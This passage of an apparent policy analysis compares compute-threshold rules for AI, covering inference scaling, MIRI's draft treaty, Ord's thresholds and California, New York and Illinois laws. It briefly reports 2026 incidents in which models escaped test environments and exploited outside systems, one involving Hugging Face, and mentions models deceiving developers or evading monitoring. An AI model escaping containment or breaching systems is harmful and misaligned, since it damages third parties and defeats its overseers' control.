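| 10 times | 68 | 160 | 560 |
| 20 times | 240 | 730 | 3,800 |

A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the data can't show how wrong the line might be. Five or six ordinary models would show how far the scores scatter around the line, or whether the trend curves. The calculation also extends the line beyond the data, from GPT-4.5's score of 137 to 149, and no ordinary model scores near 149 to show whether the trend continues that far.

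The two models also differed in more than compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 nine months after GPT-4o and probably trained it on better data with better methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effect of such improvements. They combined training methods and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on them with up to 10^19 operations. Improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, and improvements in the models made it another 3.7 times as efficient. If 3 of GPT-4.5's 10 extra points came from such improvements, compute accounts for only 7, and the factor rises from 160 to about 1,400.

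The loss data do not confirm the tenfold ratio. GPT-4.5's loss is 3 percent lower than GPT-4o's, which corresponds to less than twice the compute on the 2020 scaling curve. The factor for o3 would then be only about 4. However, that curve describes ordinary text and much smaller models, so it may not apply to OpenAI's code.

Epoch AI's estimate of a roughly tenfold gain from reasoning methods is better founded because it rests on more than one pair of models, though Epoch AI calls it rough and says it depends on the test. It is consistent with Kaplan's figures if a tenfold gain corresponds to o1's 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 would then have taken about 4.4 times as much compute as GPT-4o, and the gain to o3 would be about 26-fold. A range from about 10-fold to a few hundredfold seems fair for the whole step from GPT-4o to o3. With a gain in that range, a model pre-trained with 6×10^25 operations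 would perform like one pre-trained with anywhere from 6×10^26 to more than 10^28.

Even the low end would use up Heim and Koessler's buffer in less than a year. This is a fairer test of the buffer than the techniques in the 2023 survey, because GPT-4o was already a finished product with ordinary post-training. However, the index relies heavily on the kinds of problems where reasoning training helps most. The gain in a particular dangerous ability could be smaller or larger.

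### More computation per answer

Once a model has learned to reason, a user can often get better answers by paying for more computation. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this could break the whole approach of regulating models by training compute. Earlier research found that a tenfold increase in inference compute often helps as much as a threefold to tenfold increase in pre-training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb:

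effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

By this calculation, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual computation is equivalent to one trained with 10^26.8 operations (24 + 2.8 = 26.8). That is close to 10^27, although the model's actual training compute is below every general threshold discussed so far.

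Ruiloba Portilla's factor of 14 supports a rate of this size, because it works out to 0.86 orders of magnitude of training for each order of magnitude of tokens.

If models become dangerous at 10^27 operations, as assumed earlier, the hypothetical model, with 6×10^25, needs a 17-fold gain to become dangerous. By Ord's rule, that takes 56 times the usual computation per answer. A 2,000-token answer normally takes the model 2×10^15 operations, which cost about a seventh of a cent at Clark's price. The enhanced answer would therefore cost about eight cents, or perhaps several times more, because chips usually run less efficiently when answering questions than in training. Pre-training a model with 10^27 operations, by comparison, would cost about $700 million.

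Ord notes that heavy use of inference makes published or stolen weights less dangerous in one respect, because whoever runs them has to pay for the inference. If every answer takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. That limits large-scale misuse, such as automated fraud, but not misuse that needs only one good answer.

Ord also notes the argument's main limit, which is that many techniques reach a performance plateau that no amount of extra computation can exceed, and getting past it takes substantial research. A model as capable as GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the computation. The rule of thumb does not include this limit, so it gives absurd results for large factors. Plateaus can move, though. On one reasoning test, o3 made use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini without its performance leveling off.

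The benefit also depends on the task. Ord expects extra inference to help most when a program can check the answer, when people would need to think methodically, or when the task takes people a long time. Finding a flaw in software meets all three conditions, while recalling an obscure fact meets none. A model that never learned the fact in pre-training will not find it by thinking longer.

Developers can also spend inference compute during training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its network suggested moves, and a search program ran the network thousands of times per move to look further ahead. After this stronger combination had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the network to choose the same moves without the search, and then repeated the process. If language models improve in this way, a compute threshold would remain more effective, because the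 European rules would count the operations used to generate the training examples, as long as the examples stay private. No existing law counts the operations a customer pays for.

Ord suggests a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from extra inference. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that governments wrote their rules assuming that better models would come from larger pre-training runs.

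### Pre-training since early 2026

Ord and Caputo both wrote in early 2025, when several companies had reportedly struggled to improve their models through larger pre-training runs. OpenAI's data confirm that OpenAI had this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

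Then pre-training began to improve quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI has since trained a model with a loss of about 0.76. Reducing loss to that level from GPT-4.5's 0.876 would take about five years at the old rate and nine months at the new one.

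OpenAI says the model at 0.76 achieved groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further new abilities at around 0.7. Reasoning models build on this base. According to Raschka, a model gets its knowledge from pre-training, and post-training helps it use that knowledge. A better pre-trained model can also learn from harder problems.

The sevenfold figure is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts the acceleration between 4 and 10 times, depending on how METR fits the trend. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, which may make the earliest losses hard to compare with later ones. That could distort the slow trend before 2026, but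 it would not explain the steep fall afterward.

Even if the acceleration is real, it may not continue. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then benefited all at once from delayed research and unused computing power. This explanation seems at least as likely as a lasting change of pace. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was smaller because its loss had never stopped falling.

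Test scores did not jump to match the sudden fall in loss. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in early 2026. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional tokens, so scores can rise while loss is flat, and loss can fall without an equal jump in scores.

Pachocki nevertheless proposes loss as a basis for shared safety limits. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because better data and algorithms lower it even if the number of operations stays the same.

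Kaplan sees three drawbacks to a limit on loss, according to oaoage's summary. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can also change the loss figure through how they arrange training or format the test. And a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic would instead track several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The third objection applies equally to a law that counts only pre-training operations, as Heim and Koessler recommended, because reinforcement learning would be the obvious way to improve a model without adding to the counted total.

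The loss data are good evidence that pre-training still matters, but weaker evidence that the number of training operations does. OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training operations instead. Part of the fall in loss may come from better data, as in Patel and Han's experiments. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations, including post-training. This also suggests that efficiency matters a great deal.

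## Proposals with a separate threshold for post-training

Most of the laws described so far compare a model's total training compute with a single threshold, so a small amount of very effective reinforcement learning barely changes the total. SB 1047 and the EU's one-third rule have separate limits for later training, but both are too high to catch improvements that take little compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, has proposed a limit hundreds of times lower than these. Toby Ord has suggested that the amount of pre-training a model can have before a law covers it should depend on its post-training.

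### A treaty with three thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it. The four authors, from MIRI's technical governance team, acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

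| Training | Rule | Cost at Clark's price |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Up to $7,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance approval and monitoring | $7,000 to $700,000 |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | More than $700,000 |
| Post-training above 10^23 | Prohibited | More than $70,000 |

For a run that needs approval, the developer would have to give the coalition's technical body access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

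"Post-training" here means any training after pre-training, as well as any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect.

### Where the numbers come from

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training or say how many operations superintelligence would take. They therefore set the main limit at 10^24 operations, slightly below the training compute of some models they considered safe that were near the state of the art in mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (3×10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5×10^24). They describe the gap between the limit and the level they expect to be dangerous as a buffer against better algorithms.

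The 10^22 threshold depends on how much computation people can do without monitoring. The treaty would move every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips into monitored facilities. At half their peak speed in a low-precision format, 16 chips perform about 1.6×10^16 operations per second, so they would take a week to reach 10^22 operations. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to cross that threshold by accident, and a secret run on 16 chips would take two years to reach the higher threshold of 10^24.

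The 10^23 limit is meant mainly for existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and the weights of many were public. The coalition could not stop people from using these models, but Scher and colleagues think it could prevent large modifications to them. They don't explain why "large" should begin at 10^23. The limit is also easier to break in secret than the main one, because 16 chips would reach it in about ten weeks.

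### Why prevention leads to a lower threshold

MIRI's main limit is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one, although crossing it has far heavier consequences. Heim and Koessler argued instead that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, because covering a harmless model does more harm when the rules are strict.

The difference comes from how much harm a missed model could do. If a disclosure law misses a dangerous model, the regulator lacks a report but may still be able to act later, whereas there may be no later opportunity if a treaty against superintelligence misses one. By the earlier calculation, if setting a threshold too high does 99 times as much harm as setting it too low, the threshold should have a 99 percent chance of being low enough. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent risk of extinction would justify their treaty, and someone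 who accepts that estimate should want a very cautious threshold. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny could reasonably reject it, since the treaty would also prevent many useful models from being developed.

A practical reason to stop early is that controlling training is no longer enough once a model exists that can do great harm when someone runs it. Governments would then have to monitor how people use the model, which Scher and colleagues consider more invasive and much harder to verify.

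### How long the buffer lasts

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the frontier models of 2025 as not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. The largest were trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the agreement's 10^24 limit left a safety margin of at least a factor of 100. But MIRI expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and by then better algorithms would have used up some of that margin.

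Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. A month later, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reported much faster progress. It took several scores on an index of AI tests and measured how fast the least training compute used to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. It forecast a decline of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold. These figures include post-training, whereas the older estimate mostly covered pre-training.

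| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Margin used after one year | After two years | Time until a factor of 100 is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 4.2 years |
| 20 times | 20 times | 400 times | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 60 times | 3,600 times | 1.1 years |

If the 20-fold forecast was right, a training run of 10^24 operations in late 2026 could match one of 2×10^25 from late 2025. The whole margin would be gone after a year and a half, the middle of MIRI's range for when the treaty might take effect. The forecast may be too high. It measures how little compute developers need to match abilities that others have already reached, which may be easier than extending the frontier. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought the analysis overestimated progress but considered threefold too low.

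Once in force, the treaty would try to stop this progress instead of leaving room for it. It would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, and inspectors would reject runs that used new techniques. In the earlier safety margin formula, this means holding the gain G close to 1. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that no fixed threshold can remain effective without it. If progress continued at threefold a year, the coalition would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, almost two years of progress at the threefold rate.

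If a new technique appeared anyway, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately, which is much faster than the EU's process. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

### Ord's two thresholds

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord is concerned about models that become much more capable when they spend more computation on each answer. He suggests that regulation could cover all models with more than 10^26 operations of pre-training, plus those above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their post-training lets them benefit from heavy use of inference. Both thresholds count only pre-training operations, and which one applies depends on the effect of post-training, regardless of how many operations it takes.

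By Ord's rule of thumb, a model pre-trained with 10^24 operations needs about 700 times the usual computation per answer to match one pre-trained with 10^26. The hypothetical model, pre-trained with 6×10^25 operations, needs only about twice the usual amount.

The table applies both proposals to the invented model, assuming that its reinforcement learning teaches it to reason.

| Situation | MIRI's treaty | Ord's thresholds |
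|---|---|---|
| A developer plans to pre-train it, without reasoning training | Prohibited: 60 times the limit | Not covered |
| A developer plans to pre-train it and teach it to reason | Prohibited | Covered |
| It already exists without reasoning training, and its owner adds the 2×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning | Prohibited: 200 times the post-training limit | Covered |
| It already exists with reasoning training, and a customer gives it better agent software | Allowed | Already covered |

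Models covered by Ord's thresholds would face some form of extra oversight, not a ban. He makes the suggestion in a single sentence and concedes that it would be more complex and have "fewer bright lines" than a single threshold. The hardest part would be defining post-training that lets a model benefit from inference, because almost any model does somewhat better if it writes several answers and submits the most common one. A regulator could require a test of how much scores rise when the model uses 100 times as many tokens, but it would then have to test models to determine which ones the threshold covers.

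The lower threshold would also tend to replace the higher one, because nearly every new language model above 10^24 operations would meet the condition as reasoning training becomes standard. In mid-2025, Ord's thresholds would have covered at most the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues counted, and fewer if many of them could not reason. That is still many more than the handful above 10^26.

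### What a separate threshold catches

DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows the advantage of counting post-training separately. Its reinforcement learning took roughly 6×10^23 operations, about a fifth as many as the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3, but made the model far better at mathematics. Adding those operations to V3's total raises it from 3×10^24 to 3.6×10^24, which crosses no existing general threshold. However, the reinforcement learning alone used six times as many operations as MIRI's post-training limit allows.

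Gains like this are too large to regulate only through a threshold on total training compute, which barely reflects them. The article *METR Time Horizons* estimates that two years of faster progress would let models complete tasks about ten times as long as they otherwise could. It attributes the faster progress to methods such as reinforcement learning, which use only a fraction of total training compute.

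MIRI's limit is also a fixed number, unlike the European Commission's one-third rule. A fixed number has an advantage for prevention because it is tightest for the largest models, which are probably the closest to being dangerous. Reinforcement learning on the invented model takes about 4×10^12 operations per token, so the limit of 10^23 operations would allow 25 billion tokens. A model with a hundredth as many parameters could train on 100 times as many tokens.

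Even so, the ban would not cover some of the techniques in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues. Its threshold of 10^23 operations is 0.17 percent of the invented model's pre-training. Teaching the model to use tools, as in Toolformer, would take about 0.1 percent, and training a verifier 0.05 percent, so both would need approval but would not be banned. Training like InstructGPT's (0.3 percent) or Minerva's (10 percent) would be banned. Removing a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars would not require approval.

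### Costs and gaps

Lower thresholds would require regulators to monitor more training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, cloud companies often let customers rent enough chips for a run of about 10^24 operations, sometimes with only a few hours' notice. Many more companies and universities could carry out post-training runs of 10^23 operations. MIRI's treaty would monitor nearly all large clusters, but an ordinary national law would lack such a system.

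The boundary between pre-training and post-training is another problem. Scher and colleagues define pre-training as the initial training on large data sets before any adaptation to particular tasks, including any reinforcement learning done that early. The developer of a new model could mix reasoning problems into this stage and argue that only the 10^24 limit applied. Developers of older models couldn't do this, because any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training. A date is much harder to dispute than the purpose of a training run. National laws could use the same idea by setting a separate limit for all training after a model's first safety assessment.

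The articles that define and set the limits also don't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. Under a literal reading, someone could modify a model through a series of runs, each just below 10^22 operations, without needing approval for any of them.

Synthetic data is a larger gap. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so using another model to write training text doesn't clearly count. Suppose the invented model existed before the treaty and its owner used it to write the training text for a new model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^24 operations trains a model with about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. The invented model would use 1.8×10^24 operations to write those tokens, almost twice the limit, yet the official total might include none of those operations. Inspectors would see the data and could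 refuse to approve the run, but the threshold itself would not stop it.

Neither proposal limits improvements made without training. MIRI's approved list covers only methods that change a model's parameters, which leaves out prompting, and its three thresholds don't apply to tools, agent software or longer reasoning. These would become the main ways to improve existing models. Each year of delay also adds stronger models to those people could keep using.

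### A reply on inference scaling

In August 2026 Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in MIRI's governance program, examined whether extra inference makes thresholds like these ineffective. His analysis does not necessarily represent MIRI's view. He grouped published test results by the models' training compute and the number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. He used tokens as a measure of inference compute, although each token takes more operations in a larger model. He also relied on outside estimates of training compute for most closed models.

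He found that cutting training compute by a factor of ten took roughly 14 times as many tokens. He reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but that is a factor of about 25. Neither figure contradicts Ord, because Ord's rule implies almost exactly 1.4 orders of magnitude, and a factor of 14 would mean that replacing training compute takes even less inference than Ord assumed.

The case against Ord's worry therefore depends on the other two findings, that scores level off and that models with more training compute do better at any number of tokens. The finding about training compute could partly reflect better data and methods at the companies that train the largest models. Comparing two OpenAI models released on the same day avoids most of that problem. The larger, gpt-oss-120B, used nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20B and scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. It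 also gained five times as much from each additional token on a scientific programming test, although the smaller model gained more on a test of tool use.

The limit on useful tokens is less reassuring, because it has generally risen over time. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the evidence is mixed. He thinks it weakens Ord's concern about finished models, but not the concern that developers could repeatedly train new models on data written with long reasoning. The cost of running one set of tests at a given level of performance fell about 73-fold a year, so such data is becoming much cheaper to produce. Public data can't show whether developers are already training models this way.

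The analysis gives good reasons to keep using training compute as a measure. It does not show that a threshold of 10^24 FLOP is low enough, and Ruiloba Portilla does not settle how much inference should affect MIRI's numbers.

### Limits on running models

A more direct response is to regulate inference itself. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a hard cap on training compute and a cap on how fast an AI system can run. An appendix gives example limits of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for inference. It adds the compute used for fine-tuning and for preparing fine-tuning data to the base model's total. It also includes the teacher's training compute in a distilled model's total, as Casper and colleagues recommended.

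The speed limit is meant to prevent runaway superintelligence and would do little to prevent misuse. At 10^20 operations per second, the hypothetical model could write 100 million tokens every second. The heavily enhanced answer in the earlier example, which took 56 times the usual computation, would use a thousandth of the computation allowed each second.

Ansari rated twenty smaller interventions for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. Large providers count the tokens that models use for reasoning, identify account holders, limit how much each customer can use and suspend accounts. A regulator could therefore require providers to review customers who use unusually large amounts of computation per answer, without waiting for new technology. Most heavy users are probably harmless, so the review would have to examine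 what customers were doing, which raises privacy problems that counting training operations does not.

These measures work best against ordinary customers of a cooperative company. Ansari rated thirteen of the twenty as adequate against users with few resources, but none as adequate against a state that runs models on its own computers. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, though a second rater checked seven and agreed on five. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model's weights but leave outside controls, such as account limits, in place. Providers' controls do not apply at all when people run models with published weights on their own machines. Ansari therefore treats rules on inference as a complement to controls on chips.

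MIRI's treaty has such controls, but they would not cover the smallest clusters. Sixteen H100 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the invented model's 500 billion parameters at one byte each. At half their peak speed, they could produce one of the heavily enhanced answers about every seven seconds. Even if the chips ran several times slower, an unmonitored cluster costing about $500,000 could produce thousands of these answers a day.

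## State laws and the 2026 dispute over lowering the line to 10^25

The federal rules are gone, but the American threshold of 10^26 operations remains in state law. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. These laws mostly require developers to publish information and report serious incidents, much less than SB 1047 would have required.

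In 2026 it became clear that many leading models fall below 10^26 operations. Anthropic had been proposing since June that the rules cover large developers' models from 10^25 operations, and on December 7 two California lawmakers introduced bills with the same threshold. David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, objects that 10^25 is a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models and that the lower threshold would burden small firms.

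### What counts towards 10^26

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 left open whether this later compute counts.

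Suppose the developer of the invented model gives it another round of reinforcement learning a year after release, using 3×10^25 operations.

| Stage | Operations | Total under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6×10^25 | 6×10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 2×10^25 | 8×10^25 |
| Further reinforcement learning | 3×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 |

The extra training makes the model a frontier model. The developer must publish a report on the new version by the time that version is released. The old version used 8×10^25 operations, so the law still doesn't cover it, even if customers keep using it.

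The act doesn't mention synthetic data. Counting the 1×10^25 operations used to generate the hypothetical model's training text as part of the original run would raise the updated total from 1.1×10^26 to 1.2×10^26, but both are above the 10^26 line. If the update took only 1.5×10^25 operations, counting the synthetic data would push the total over the line, from 9.5×10^25 to 1.05×10^26.

Counting later training helps only when that training uses a lot of compute. A round of reinforcement learning as small as R1-Zero's would leave the hypothetical model unregulated, however much the model improved. For models already above the line, the act relies more on judgment. Each large developer must explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company can base that decision on test results instead of operation counts, though it can also choose a lenient standard.

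The definitions leave a gap when another company does the later training. A frontier developer is someone who trains a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the definition. If the invented model's weights were public and an outside company added 3×10^25 operations, the result would be a frontier model, because the original run counts. But the outside company would have used only 3×10^25 operations itself. On a literal reading, neither company would be a frontier developer. Under the EU's one-third rule, an outside company that added slightly more than 3×10^25 operations would take on a provider's duties.

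### The $500 million revenue test

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its size, to publish basic information about each new frontier model, such as the intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk.

The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities. When they release a frontier model, they must summarize their assessment of its risks. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models,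 normally every three months. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test to the bill to protect smaller startups. Late in the legislative process, an amendment raised the figure to its present $500 million. Another removed foundation models below the compute line, which an earlier version had covered. The committee's September analysis (2025) lists both among the amendments that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

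Revenue is a reasonable guide to which rules a company can afford to follow, but it poorly predicts what the company can build. A laboratory with no revenue could raise $1 billion from investors, spend $700 million of it on a training run of 10^27 operations, and still have only the basic duties under SB 53. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million this year also doesn't become a large developer until next January.

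### A yearly review that can only recommend

California law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department has to consider thresholds in federal and international rules and hear from companies, academics and open-source developers. It should also prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria favor definitions based on training compute over definitions based on tests of a model's abilities.

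The department can only advise the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, which would have been much faster. If a powerful new post-training technique appeared in January 2027, just after the first review, the definition might not change until January 2029, because the next review is due by January 2028 and a law passed that year would normally take effect the following January. The margin in the D/G formula would then have to last two years, and SB 53 leaves no explicit margin.

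The review is also meant to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This standard is relative, like the EU's "high-impact capabilities". It would normally push the threshold up, because the largest training runs keep growing, but it is a reason to lower the threshold if developers are building some of the best models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

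### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says SB 53 inspired both.

*New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in the trade publication The Paypers, reports that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident under New York's law, compared with 15 days under California's. New York's publication and reporting duties apply above the same $500 million in annual revenue as California's, and its fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is also California's maximum. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California had planned audits from 2030,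 but dropped them from SB 53 before it passed.

SB 53 has no separate rule for distilled models. New York's legislature included one in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, plus any model distilled from one of them at a computing cost above $5 million. At Clark's price, $5 million pays for about 7×10^24 operations, so the line for distilled models was in effect about 14 times lower than 10^26. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

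The 2025 rule is a useful answer to the problem Casper and colleagues and the European Commission disagreed about. It would cover many strong students of large models without adding the teacher's whole training compute to the student's total. A one-billion-parameter student would usually cost too little to qualify. The rule would still miss students whose teachers were trained with less than 10^26 operations, which is a bigger gap now that many leading models are below that threshold.

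In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, compares the three states. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good argument for light duties, but it also counts against a fixed compute threshold, which is a detailed rule. As methods change, developers can still publish useful reports, but a threshold chosen for the models of 2023 gradually covers the wrong ones.

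### Leading models below the line

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and an author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper, said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The statement supports Anthropic's case for a lower line, so the company had a reason to publicize it. But it is also an awkward admission, because it means that SB 53's rules for frontier models do not apply to most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

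Under SB 53, training a single model above 10^26 is enough to make a company a frontier developer, but the main duties apply only to its frontier models. A company with one model at 2×10^26 could release a better one at 9×10^25 without publishing the report that the act requires for the larger one. The act also encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

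This became a practical problem in 2026, when models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside companies' systems. One incident involved an OpenAI model and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In November, California's Government Operations Agency, working with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, published a report on strengthening the state's rules. According to McCandlish, the report found that relying on the 10^26 line alone had left incidents such as the one at Hugging Face out of scope.

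The governor's office summarized the report's recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards for "all AI companies", require independent testing during training and after release, and expand incident reporting. It would also gain the power to order a dangerous model shut down and to cap the use of AI to build its successors. Read literally, standards for all AI companies would need no compute threshold, but the bills that followed kept one and lowered it.

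A lower threshold would not necessarily have brought the Hugging Face incident under SB 53, because the act defines critical safety incidents narrowly. The definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. A model trained with 10^27 operations could break into another company's database without meeting any of these conditions. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

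Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act* (2026), a summary of one of the December bills, gives a more cautious account than McCandlish's. It says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the reporting threshold, and that much of what the public knows about them came from companies' voluntary statements. Changing only the compute line or only the definition of an incident would have left a large gap.

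Singer and colleagues also think more laws should follow SB 53, which they describe as a way to gather evidence for them. They list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. Some contributors to their report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so the report has ties to several parties in this dispute.

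### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

Anthropic's proposal would apply only to models that exceed 10^25 operations and come from large developers. Sacks's objection is about the distance from the leading models and the burden on small firms.

If 10^25 operations is a hundredth of the leading models' training compute, those models took about 10^27. The largest training runs may well have reached that. But Anthropic is also a leading developer, and by McCandlish's account, most of its 2026 Claude models used less than ten times 10^25 operations. Sacks's ratio can therefore be right for the biggest models and still be misleading about how much computation a highly capable model needs. A threshold at 10^26, a tenth of 10^27, would look reasonable by his measure but would miss most of the 2026 Claude models.

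The objection's concern about small firms does not apply to Anthropic's proposal as long as the proposal keeps its size condition, which exempts them. Under SB 53's revenue test, for example, a startup with $20 million in revenue could train a model with 5×10^25 operations and would not be a large developer. The concern would be serious if compute were the only test. By Clark's estimate, adjusted for cheaper chips, a run of 10^25 operations now costs about $3.5 million, which many startups can afford.

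Large developers would have to report on more models, but the EU already imposes heavier duties starting at 10^25. Those that sell their models in Europe should therefore have already done most of the compute counting and much of the testing.

Sacks's objection is stronger as a warning that lawmakers could adopt 10^25 and weaken or remove the size condition. One of the December bills partly does this.

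### AB 1 and a test of research spending

Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, the ASSURE Act (AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement), would rewrite SB 53. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations and treat AI's ability to improve itself as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill and considers it close to what SB 53 should have been.

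AB 1 would also replace the revenue test, defining a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. These companies would have to let evaluators assigned by the state work inside them. The Engadget article *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) notes that the bill would cover more companies and also regulate the development of models.

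Some duties would apply to frontier developers of any size. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. They would also have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at immediate risk. The bill expands the definition of an incident to cover the loss of control seen in the summer of 2026. Sacks has a point here, because a startup that spends $14 million on a model of 2×10^25 operations would have no duties under SB 53 but some under AB 1.

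Spending is still a better size test than revenue for this purpose because it depends on how much frontier research a company does. The invented companies below show the difference. The last column refers to SB 27, the other bill introduced that day.

| Company | SB 53 | AB 1 | SB 27's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: $5 million in revenue, $20 million of research, largest model 2×10^25 | Not covered | Basic duties | Not covered |
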